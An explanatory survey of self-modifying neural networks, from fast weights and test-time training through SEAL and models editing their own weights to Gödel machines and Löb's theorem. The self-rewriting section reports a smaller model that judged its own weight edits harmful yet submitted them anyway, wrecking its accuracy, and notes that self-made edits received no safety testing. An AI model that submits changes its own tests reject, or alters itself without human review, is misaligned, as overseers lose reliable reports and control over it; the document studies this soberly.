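Researchers call the quickly changing weights "fast weights", and the idea is much older than language models. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut published a paper on using fast weights to restore old memories. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that learn to control fast-weight memories. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), linear attention later revived the idea. Test-time training began in computer vision, and researchers then scaled it up to language models.

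Comparing how test-time training and linear attention write to memory shows how they are related. Linear attention can store a key and its value by multiplying them and adding the result to a table of weights. If it stores the key 1 with the value 2 twice, an input of 1 returns 4 instead of 2. The delta rule, an older learning rule, first checks what the memory returns for the key, then adds only the difference between that and the correct value. With a step size of 1, the first write makes the weight 2 and the second changes nothing. The delta rule is the gradient step above, applied to a memory that consists of one table of weights.

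*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites two mathematical results showing that test-time training on keys and values is a form of learned linear attention. Whether W is a changing weight or a temporary state of the network is therefore partly a matter of wording. Like weights, the numbers in W multiply an input to give an output, but they last no longer than a state would.

In a fast-weight network of this kind, the part that updates the weights stays fixed during use. Schmidhuber removed that division in 1993 with a "self-referential" weight matrix, which can modify itself, including the part that determines how it makes later changes. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes a 2022 version by Irie and others, in which the matrix generates the quantities for its own update and then applies them with the delta rule.

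### Titans: surprise, momentum and forgetting

In 2024, Yu Sun and other researchers introduced test-time-training layers, which put a memory inside a language model and update it by gradient steps as the model reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, extended the design.

They interpret the slope of the memory's error as surprise. If the memory already returns the right value for a token, the slope is zero and nothing changes. If its answer is far off, the slope is steep and the token leaves a strong trace. The trouble is that important details often follow a surprising moment without being surprising themselves. Titans therefore carries some of the last update forward, which is called momentum, and it shrinks the old weights a little at each step so that the memory can forget:

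S_t = βS_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t = (1 − α)W_(t−1) + S_t

S is the update, β is the share of the previous update that carries over, and α is the share of the old memory that fades.

With the same pair as before, β = 0.5 and no forgetting, the first update is again 1. The second update is 0.5 left over from the first plus 0.5 of new surprise, so the weight reaches 2 instead of 1.5. If the pair comes a third time, there is no surprise left, but momentum still adds 0.5, which takes the weight past its target to 2.5. With α = 0.1, the weight after the second update would be 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. A trained Titans model recalculates β, η and α for each token, so it can drop the momentum when the subject changes or clear the memory by setting α close to 1.

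A Titans model usually combines this memory with ordinary attention over a limited stretch of recent text. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with up to 760 million weights, which is small for a language model. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of mostly common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer.

The differences were larger when a model had to find one item hidden in a long text. In the hardest version of this test, at about 16,000 tokens, a test-time-training layer scored 0%, while the Titans memory scored 80.6% on its own and 95.2% when combined with attention. Forgetting and momentum, the two additions to the update rule, both contributed. In a separate long-text test, removing forgetting lowered the memory's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%.

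*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent rebuild of the model, found that the memory did recover information that would otherwise be lost when a model processes text in pieces. But with the rest of the network frozen, updating the memory wasn't enough for the model to learn meaningfully while in use. The rest of the network apparently has to be trained to use what the memory stores.

### What Nested Learning means by "self-modifying"

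*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole model as a set of learning processes, each updating at its own speed. On this view, the attention in a transformer updates with every token, and the feed-forward layers never update after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds parts that update at some speeds in between.

One half of Hope is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update on different schedules. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. The faster blocks adapt quickly and the slower ones keep information for longer, so a slow block may still hold something that a fast one has overwritten.

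Behrouz and colleagues call the other half self-modifying. In Titans, fixed tables produce the keys, the values, the step size and the rate of forgetting. Hope replaces nearly all of these tables with small memories that also change as the model reads. The researchers don't count this alone as self-modification, because every target still comes from the tokens, so they have each memory produce its own target. The memory converts the token's value v into a new value v̂, and the update moves the memory toward v̂. What a memory has already learned therefore affects what it learns next, much as in Schmidhuber's 1993 design, which the researchers name as an inspiration.

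An example with one weight shows how this works and why it can go wrong. Suppose the weight is 1, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size is 0.5. If the target is always 2, repeated updates move the weight to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2. If the memory instead makes its own target by multiplying the value by its current weight, the first target is also 2 and the weight again moves to 1.5. But the next target is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which moves the weight to 2.25, and the one after that is 4.5, so the gap between the weight and its target widens with each update.

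Hope's full formula also shrinks the old weights, which counteracts this kind of growth. But the problem isn't confined to toy examples. *VisionHOPE* adapted the self-modifying half to image recognition, found that the unconstrained update hindered stability, and addressed this by controlling the step size.

The largest Hope model trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0% on the same kind of reasoning tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard transformer. Replacing the changing memory that produces values with a fixed table lowered average accuracy from 58.1% to 55.1%, so the self-modifying part seems to help. Hope also scored 100% at telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, a test the transformer failed on longer sequences. The 2022 self-referential matrix had a perfect score too, but its training can't run in parallel,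 which makes it hard to scale up.

Hope's most striking results on continual learning are weaker evidence for self-modification. In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from material in its context. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned when given the languages in sequence. A Hope variant with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model did when given each language separately. But this variant used ordinary attention instead of the self-modifying memory, so the improvement came from the blocks with different schedules.

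Hope is also worse than a transformer at exact recall. When the researchers hid several labelled items in about 16,000 tokens and asked for one, the transformer was right 61.4% of the time and Hope 14.8%. A transformer keeps every key and value, while Hope has to fit the whole text into a memory that doesn't grow.

### Larger models and real use in 2026

Titans and Hope need training from scratch, which is expensive for a design that hasn't been shown to work at scale. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid this by turning part of an existing language model into the memory. They use the last table of weights in its feed-forward layers and update it in chunks as the model reads. Earlier designs trained the memory to reproduce a value taken from the current token, but theirs trains it for the model's main task, predicting the next token. *Test-Time Training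 with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that every prompt already contains the targets for this training, because each token is the correct prediction from the tokens before it.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* notes that test-time training methods have been reported to improve retrieval only after tens of billions of tokens of further training. A developer can't expect the same benefit from just turning on gradient steps in a finished model.

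*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports one of the year's stronger results. Its models, which had up to 1.3 billion weights, found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training. This is encouraging, but finding a passkey is an easy test. In the *Titans* experiments, the test-time-training layer that found nothing in the hardest version of the test scored 88.4% on passkeys at the same length.

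The clearest use of this kind of memory in released models is in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, which combine ordinary attention with layers called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these layers keeps a table of numbers and updates it with the delta rule plus a forgetting factor. This is close to the one-table memory described above, but it lacks the momentum and extra layers of Titans and the self-generated targets of Hope. Released models therefore already do a mild form of learning while reading, though most people would call the table a state rather than a set of weights.

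### What the updates cost, and who sets the rule

Updating after every token makes poor use of modern chips, which are fastest when they do many calculations at once, because each step depends on the result of the last. Most designs therefore split the text into chunks and calculate every slope in a chunk from the weights at its start, which changes the result. In the first worked example, treating both pairs as one chunk gives two slopes of −2, and the weight moves from 0 to 2 instead of to 1 and then 1.5. The target is 2, but a third pair in the same chunk would take the weight past it to 3. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* aims to recover some of the lost detail, such as a separate learning rate and momentum for each token, at about the same training speed.

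A deeper memory stores more but takes longer to train, and a memory of any fixed size eventually has to forget some of what it stored. Behrouz and colleagues describe forgetting as a natural consequence of compression and write that Hope has not "solved" it in general.

These systems all apply each update to the memory as soon as it is computed, without first testing whether to accept it. Surprise measures only how far a token departs from what the memory would return, so a false statement can be just as surprising as a true one and leave just as strong a trace.

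People also decide how the updates work. Even in Hope, the designers chose the error that the memory reduces, the formula for reducing it, the shape of each memory and the schedule of updates, and ordinary training set the starting weights. The model can adjust the targets, step sizes and rate of forgetting in that formula, but it can't replace the formula. Hope is self-modifying in the sense that what it has stored changes how it stores more, but it doesn't examine its own design and decide to improve it.

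The changes are usually short-lived as well. *Nested Learning* classes test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, because what the memory has learned is lost when the context ends. By contrast, a model that writes its own training data and keeps the resulting weights has much more control over what it becomes.

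## SEAL and self-rewriting: models that change their own weights for good

Test-time training normally discards its new weights, but other researchers have tried to make such changes permanent and to have the model do more of the work. In SEAL, a method from 2025, the model writes its own training data, and an ordinary training program uses that data to update the weights. In experiments published in November 2026, a model instead wrote code that overwrote some of its weights directly, without any training.

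### How SEAL trains a model to write its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student preparing for an exam. Many students learn more from notes in their own words than from the textbook. A language model normally trains on a text as it stands, so the MIT researchers tested whether it would learn more from a version it had rewritten. Zweiger told MIT News that they hoped the model would learn to make "the best kind of study sheet".

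Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1931 and carried trains until 1968. When prompted to list several implications of the passage, the model might write that the bridge carried trains for 37 years and was already open in 1935. The list is a self-edit because its purpose is to change the model's weights.

SEAL has two loops. The inner loop tests a single self-edit. The model reads the passage and writes the self-edit SE, and a program fine-tunes the model on it, which turns the weights θ into new weights θ′:

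θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here trains a small LoRA adapter. The changed model then answers questions about the passage without being shown the text. The share of right answers is the self-edit's score.

The outer loop is meant to teach the model to write better self-edits for any passage. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop scores all 250. The 250 changed models are used only for this scoring. For each passage, the program picks the self-edit that raised accuracy the most. It then goes back to θ and fine-tunes those weights to make the model more likely to write self-edits like the ones it picked.

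This is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a winning self-edit and 0 for the rest. In the standard formula, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to its reward, so attempts with a reward of 0 have no effect and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods but found the training unstable. A self-edit's score depends on the weights it changes, so old scores become unreliable once the model has been updated. SEAL therefore has the model write and score new self-edits in every round.

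### What the self-edits gained

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. The model could answer the questions reliably only when the passages were in its prompt. The researchers trained it on one passage at a time, and separately on 200 passages together. The table gives the percentage of questions it then answered correctly with no passage in the prompt.

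| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. About half of SEAL's 14.3-point gain on single passages came from letting the model write implications, and the rest came from the outer loop. SEAL beat training on data from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, by less than one point on single passages but by 4.4 points on 200. Further rounds of the outer loop brought diminishing returns. The outer loop may have partly taught the model to write more, since asking for longer self-edits also helped, but reinforcement learning added a similar gain on top of that.

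The second experiment used the ARC puzzles from Akyürek and colleagues' work on test-time training. They had chosen the rotations, flips and training settings by hand and applied the same ones to every puzzle. SEAL let the model choose them by writing a self-edit, a short specification of which transformations to use, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens to count in the error.

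The reported success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% for prompting without any training. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary ARC scores. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, was too small to solve most of the puzzles, so the researchers kept only those it could solve with the best training settings, 11 for training and 8 for the test. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, so 72.5% means that 29 of 40 attempts worked. The settings chosen by people succeeded every time. SEAL had learned to find many of the settings that worked, but the experiment didn't show that it could solve puzzles that test-time training couldn't.

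SEAL makes permanent self-editing possible, but most of its headline results measure changes in isolation. Each puzzle's adapter was used only for that puzzle, and the single-passage scores measured one self-edit at a time.

### Forgetting after repeated self-edits

To see what happens when the changes accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages. After each one, the model wrote a self-edit, the program updated the weights, and the updated model received the next passage. The researchers also retested the model on every earlier passage.

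Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. The model went through several updates without collapsing completely, but it was not learning continually, the way a person adds one fact to another.

The training rewarded self-edits for helping with the current passage, and the score didn't include questions about previous ones, so forgetting wasn't penalised. The researchers suggest adding such a penalty to the reward, or restricting updates to changes that interfere less with what the weights already store. They had built neither into SEAL, and wanted a baseline for how much a model forgets without such protection.

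Adding old questions to the score would make an already slow method slower. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune a model and then test it. Scoring the 250 self-edits in one round one after another would take two to three hours.

The scoring also needs questions with known answers, which SQuAD includes but most text lacks. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context. That would let the outer loop run on ordinary documents, but a model that misread a passage could write a false self-edit and questions containing the same mistake, then reward the self-edit for agreeing with them.

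Even with good questions, the score works as an acceptance test only during training. After the outer loop finishes, the program applies the model's self-edits to new passages without first checking whether they help. People also still design most of the process. In the passage experiments, the model wrote the data and the researchers tuned the settings, while in the puzzle experiments the model picked settings from a menu. *MIT News* combines the two when it describes the model as choosing its data, its learning rate and the length of its training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with a newer Qwen model, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, while SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

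Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, so it has passed peer review. The work on direct weight editing is newer and has had less scrutiny.

### GPT-6 Astra repairs a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of other neural networks and asked it to read, repair or write them the way a programmer works on code.

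The most useful result involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million weights. It tended to get stuck repeating the same reasoning. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra used Python to study the model's weights and its answers to practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in the activations of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights there, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session lasted about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

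A direction here is a particular mixture of the numbers that a layer puts out. To weaken it, an editor changes the layer's table of output weights W as follows:

W′ = W − α·u·uᵀ·W

The list u gives the direction and is scaled to length 1, uᵀ is the same list written as a row, and α is the share to remove. Suppose the layer outputs (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the output that lies along the direction is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2. With α = 0.5, the new output is (2, 1) − 0.5×2×(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). The amount along the direction has fallen from 2 to 1, and the part at right angles to it hasn't changed. This is a rank-1 change, like the patches that Dherin and colleagues calculated for prompts, but the editor saves it, so it affects every later answer.

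After the edit, scores rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K (school maths problems), and from 21% to 62.3% on IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions). The settings for producing answers were the same before and after.

Nearly all of this improvement probably came from ending the repetition. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, so about 60 more answers in every 100 finished. That is more than enough to account for the score's rise of about 40 points. The rise on IFEval fits the same explanation, since a model that never stops repeating itself can't follow instructions either.

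The researchers tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck, and found no significant improvement in its maths. Its mistakes were ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra, which no edit to a single place in the weights could correct. This suggests that Astra could remove a localised fault but couldn't supply mathematical skill.

Using only the weights of some small networks, Astra also worked out which video games they could play, and it wrote working networks for other games. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* cautions that these are relatively simple cases, in networks thousands of times smaller than Astra. It quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved and who thinks Astra's ability probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing.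 If so, the result would be less of a discovery about networks, but it would still matter in practice if a model can now run such experiments without an expert.

Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the researchers published full logs, the edited networks and the code that Astra ran. Other groups can therefore check the scores without repeating the session.

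Astra repaired a weaker model, Qwen, but Astra's own weights stayed the same, so this wasn't self-modification. Takehi and his co-authors left the study of models that edit their own weights to future work, and another group took it up within weeks.

### A model with access to its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) enabled the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 to edit itself, a process they call self-rewriting. The team is from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities.

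At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice maths problems, and a program reports how many answers were right and how many ran out of tokens. In each turn after that, the model can run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or collect its activations on texts of its choice. A session lasts a few hours and allows 200 code runs and 20 runs of the network.

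The rules exclude training. The Python session turns gradients off and blocks code that runs an optimizer, loads a model or uses the internet. The model can't edit the tables that turn input tokens into activations or activations into output tokens. It also can't multiply a whole table by one number, since that would act like changing how randomly the model picks words. The instructions also forbid edits that make the model stop early regardless of the problem.

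The model runs on its original weights while it works, and its edits affect only the test runs. This way, a bad edit can't damage the reasoning the model needs to correct it.

In the acceptance test, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems from the same random seeds, and the program counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Two runs can produce different answers even with the same seed, so a few changed answers are weak evidence of the edit's effect. The model then decides whether to submit the edit, with instructions to submit nothing if no edit clearly helps.

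In its first session, the model withdrew its edit. It could run only a few tests because answers of up to 16,384 tokens made each one slow. The researchers then ran a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the diagnosis, 80.5% of answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were right. The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and removed the difference from layer 56 of its 64 layers. Edits to the late layers made the model worse in tests, so it dropped them and tried layer 8. It averaged the activations there over 20 answers of each kind and removed 5% of the direction between the two averages. The edited model did better in three paired tests, one by only 6 answers to 5 and the last by 14 to 4, and the model submitted the edit.

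On the practice problems used in those tests, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. This gain overstates the benefit, because the model had also used these problems to find the edit and the short token limit made unfinished answers common. The researchers had specified a stricter test in advance, with 490 problems that no session had used, eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. On that test, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

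A second series of sessions produced larger gains. The program now tested each edit once on a reserved set of practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it, and the model could compare up to four edits at a time. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the model submitted nothing in two earlier sessions.

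On the same 490 problems, the edit from the first session raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The edit from the second session raised it by 4.0 points, and the edit from the eighth raised it by 6.6, from 57.2% to 63.8%. The two larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. A few of the unseen problems were reworded practice problems, but removing them didn't change the result.

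The best edit simply added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. In Qwen3.5, these are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the bias helps set how fast their memory fades. After this change, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit, while the edited model finished and answered correctly.

### Does the model keep getting better?

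Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, and their chart shows this. But the model didn't build on its own improvements, because every session started from the original weights. Each edit the model submitted replaced the previous edit, and a withdrawal left the previous edit in place.

The gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points therefore come from three separate attempts at the same problem. They happened to come in rising order, which would occur by chance one time in six. If the same edits had come in the opposite order, each replacing the last, the chart would have shown a decline from 63.8% to 57.7%.

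The gains also can't be added together. The edits from the second and eighth sessions both reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens, so they may have solved much the same problem in different ways. Applying both could help more than either alone, or it could change the model too much and damage it.

The experiments couldn't show recursive self-improvement either, since the original model did the editing every time. Fan and colleagues list a session run by the edited model as future work, so the results so far only show self-improvement by a fixed editor. The edited model might be a little better at the job, because it ends more answers on time and could waste fewer turns in loops, but there is no evidence yet that it would find better edits.

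Fan and colleagues open their paper with Turing's 1947 remark about a machine that alters its own instructions, but they leave out his caveat that this doesn't get us very far.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to improve a healthy model, either the model edited badly or it had no fault that an edit could fix. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault. In layer 30 of a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they replaced eight rows of a feed-forward weight table with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the table's weights. At 60 times, the copy still worked almost normally, but at 200 times it solved nothing.

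They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It first looked for the fault in the early layers and tried several edits that didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output table with that table's median. In layer 30, the largest was 1,397 times the median, a far higher ratio than in any other table. The model wrote a rule that capped weights at 15 times the median and applied it to that table and 19 others.

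Accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the weights in layer 30 alone would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing healthy tables. Its tests compared the repaired copy with the broken one, which scored zero, so even a clumsy repair looked like a large improvement.

The repair also helped on tasks the model hadn't used to find it. On six sets of questions about images, average accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. This makes sense if the repair removed the noise and didn't just adapt the copy to maths problems. The new values in the damaged rows bore no relation to the original ones. The researchers hadn't blocked access to the original weights on disk, but according to the session's records, none of the model's code opened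 them.

An undamaged model did all the reasoning and only the copy was broken, so Fan and colleagues go too far when they compare this with a broken robot that fixes itself. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because it had one cause and the weights were far outside the normal range. Still, the model had to think of looking for it, and smaller models with the same tools failed.

### How smaller models broke themselves

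The researchers gave the same task to versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. All three began with the same visible problem, answers that ran out of tokens.

The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model without neural network weights. The 4-billion-weight model made random changes and tested them 17 times. In every test, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding changes anyway until its edit covered 240 tables of weights and withdrew them only at the end.

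The 9-billion-weight model did the most damage. It chose its own test problems and used only ones it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its edits had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%, and it produced garbled text until it reached the token limit. A deployed system that accepted those edits automatically would have destroyed a working model.

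Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. This is plausible, because the task requires reliable code and sensible experiments, and larger models are better at both. But the comparison uses only one complete session per model size, in which each model worked on its own weights under the same limit of 16,384 tokens. The largest model withdrew its edit in that session too. Its successful edits came from later sessions with shorter answers and more room for tests. All four models belong to one family, so self-rewriting could start to work at a different size in another.

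### Removing a fault and gaining an ability

In the diagnosis, the 27-billion-weight model answered 61.7% of the practice problems correctly within a limit of 16,384 tokens and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. About 3% of its answers were finished but wrong. If the unseen problems were similar, correcting every finished wrong answer would have gained about 3 points. The best edit gained 6.6 points, so most of the gain must have come from answers that had previously run out of tokens.

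The model could therefore probably do much of the mathematics already, and the edit removed something that stopped it from finishing. The same is true of Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B. This still helps users, because an unfinished answer is useless however good its reasoning. The edit also requires no extra computation per answer, unlike methods that have a model check or repeat its work.

But once every answer finishes, further edits of this kind can't help, and the remaining mistakes are like those of Gemma 3 270M. Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler runs out of gains in the same way. None of these experiments shows a model correcting wrong answers that it finished. Someone who expects direct weight editing to lead to rapid self-improvement needs such an example, preferably on problems that the model can't solve even with far more attempts.

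SEAL comes closer on this point. After training on a self-edit, the model could answer more questions about a passage that was new to it. This was new knowledge, but it came from the passage, and the implications the model wrote only made the passage easier to absorb.

The boundary isn't always sharp. A poor setting in a network's memory could be a fault, or it could be what stops the network from following a long argument. In the second case, correcting it would give the model an ability it had never shown. A single overall score isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the model has to be tested on problems of increasing difficulty, with finished answers counted separately from correct ones.

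### How much the model did by itself

Fan and colleagues overstate the model's independence when they write that it makes every choice itself. Their instructions tell the model to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible and test changes at several strengths. The Python session also includes ready-made functions for finding the difference between two groups of activations and for weakening a direction in a weight table. The layer-8 edit does almost exactly what those functions do. The researchers acknowledge that direction removal was an established technique, in which people choose what to compare and which layers to change.

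This supports Barez's explanation of Astra's success, since both models carried out a kind of experiment that people had invented and described. The time-step edit is better evidence of independence because it didn't use the function for removing directions and gained six times as much as the layer-8 edit.

As of 26 November 2026, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times, in an article produced by its automated newsroom, had found no independent replication. The evidence covers one family of models and mostly maths problems. The most valuable replication would run many more sessions from the same starting point, to show how often an edit succeeds, and then start some sessions from an edited model.

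Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-made model for safety as well as performance, then having a person confirm it before anyone uses it. Each edit is a short program, so a reviewer can read it and undo it. But reading it may not be enough, because a reviewer can understand "raise this number by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer" without knowing how the change affects the model's answers to a dangerous request. The paper reports accuracy and whether answers finish, but no safety results.

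Testing an edit on sample problems can support it, but can't guarantee that it is an improvement everywhere. The Gödel machine instead requires a proof that the edit is an improvement.

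## The Gödel machine: changing oneself only after a proof

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will improve it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 built mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The proof requirement is about the strictest test possible for accepting a change, whereas Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrix of 1993 changed itself without any such test.

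### One cycle of the machine

The program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can use any existing learning method. A proof searcher looks for better versions of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware, what each instruction costs, how the environment may respond, and the program's own initial code. This last part isn't circular, since a program can contain all the information it needs to print itself. A further axiom states the goal as a utility function, which gives a number for how good a situation is. The usual choice is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

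u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present step and T is the last one. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Searching for proofs takes time the machine could have spent earning rewards, so the formula includes that loss too.

Suppose the program runs a robot that earns one unit of reward every ten steps and has 800,000 steps left. The searcher picks a proof technique, which is a short program that writes proofs. The technique can add a line to the proof only by adding an axiom, combining earlier lines by a rule of logic, or stating what it finds in the machine's memory, so a faulty step can't get in. The technique also writes a proposed rewrite, called switchprog, which in this case would delete the proof searcher and use the freed time to earn one unit every eight steps.

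The machine then checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem:

u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(carry on unchanged at time t₁)

If it is, and t₁ hasn't passed, the machine runs switchprog. If the technique runs out of time before reaching such a line, the searcher erases its temporary work and tries another technique.

If the rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install, it's worth 799,000 ÷ 8 = 99,875 units, compared with 80,000 for carrying on at the present rate. But carrying on also keeps the proof searcher, which might find a better rewrite. If it needed 10,000 more steps to find and install one that earns one unit every five steps, carrying on would be worth 1,000 + 790,000 ÷ 5 = 159,000 units. The target theorem for the first rewrite would then be false.

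### What the optimality theorem guarantees

This comparison is the core of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the test has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The machine therefore avoids getting stuck with the first small improvement it finds. The theorem also covers later rewrites, because the value of a rewrite includes the effects of any further changes the new program makes to itself.

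The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the one it finds is the best program possible. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with those either, but people often adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

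The result also depends on the axioms and the goal. If an axiom misdescribes the world, the machine can correctly derive a proof that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. If the utility function leaves out something the designers care about, the machine can make rewrites that increase its utility but damage what was left out.

### Why nobody has built a full version

The search is extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. To run it for 1,000 steps, the searcher may need about 10²³ steps in total, which would take three million years at a billion steps a second.

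Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10²⁰. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof for that rewrite using the slow searcher.

The Gödel machine's design allows a stronger theorem prover, which would shorten the search for a proof. But useful facts about the world would still seldom follow from axioms. A test on 490 unseen problems showed that Qwen3.5's best edit to itself helped, but proving it would require a formal account of how 27 billion weights turn each problem into an answer, and axioms about which problems people will ask.

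Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by giving the machine the axioms of probability, so that it proves statements about expected reward instead of certain outcomes. He also thinks that small rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 and the shops close at 8:30. It can't work out the best route in time, but it can easily prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. The proof relies on a closing time that someone has already supplied, so if the shops close early that day, the agent will go hungry even though its proof is valid.

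### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

A machine that accepts changes only after a proof must also justify creating a successor that works the same way. It has to prove that the successor's future decisions will be good, even though those decisions will rest on proofs that nobody has found yet.

Let T be a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. It would help the machine if T could prove that whatever T proves is true, but Löb's theorem rules this out. By the theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T also proves P. Since T is consistent, it doesn't prove every statement, so it can't prove this for every P.

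The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true." If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to proving that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. Gödel's result then implies that the enlarged system is inconsistent. The added assumption must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves P.

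In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which can approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design for such an agent runs into a difficulty from Löb's theorem, which they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can easily prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, the agent must infer "this is safe" from "T proves this is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to work through the successor's possible decisions in advance,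 which would leave little reason to build a successor that can think further ahead.

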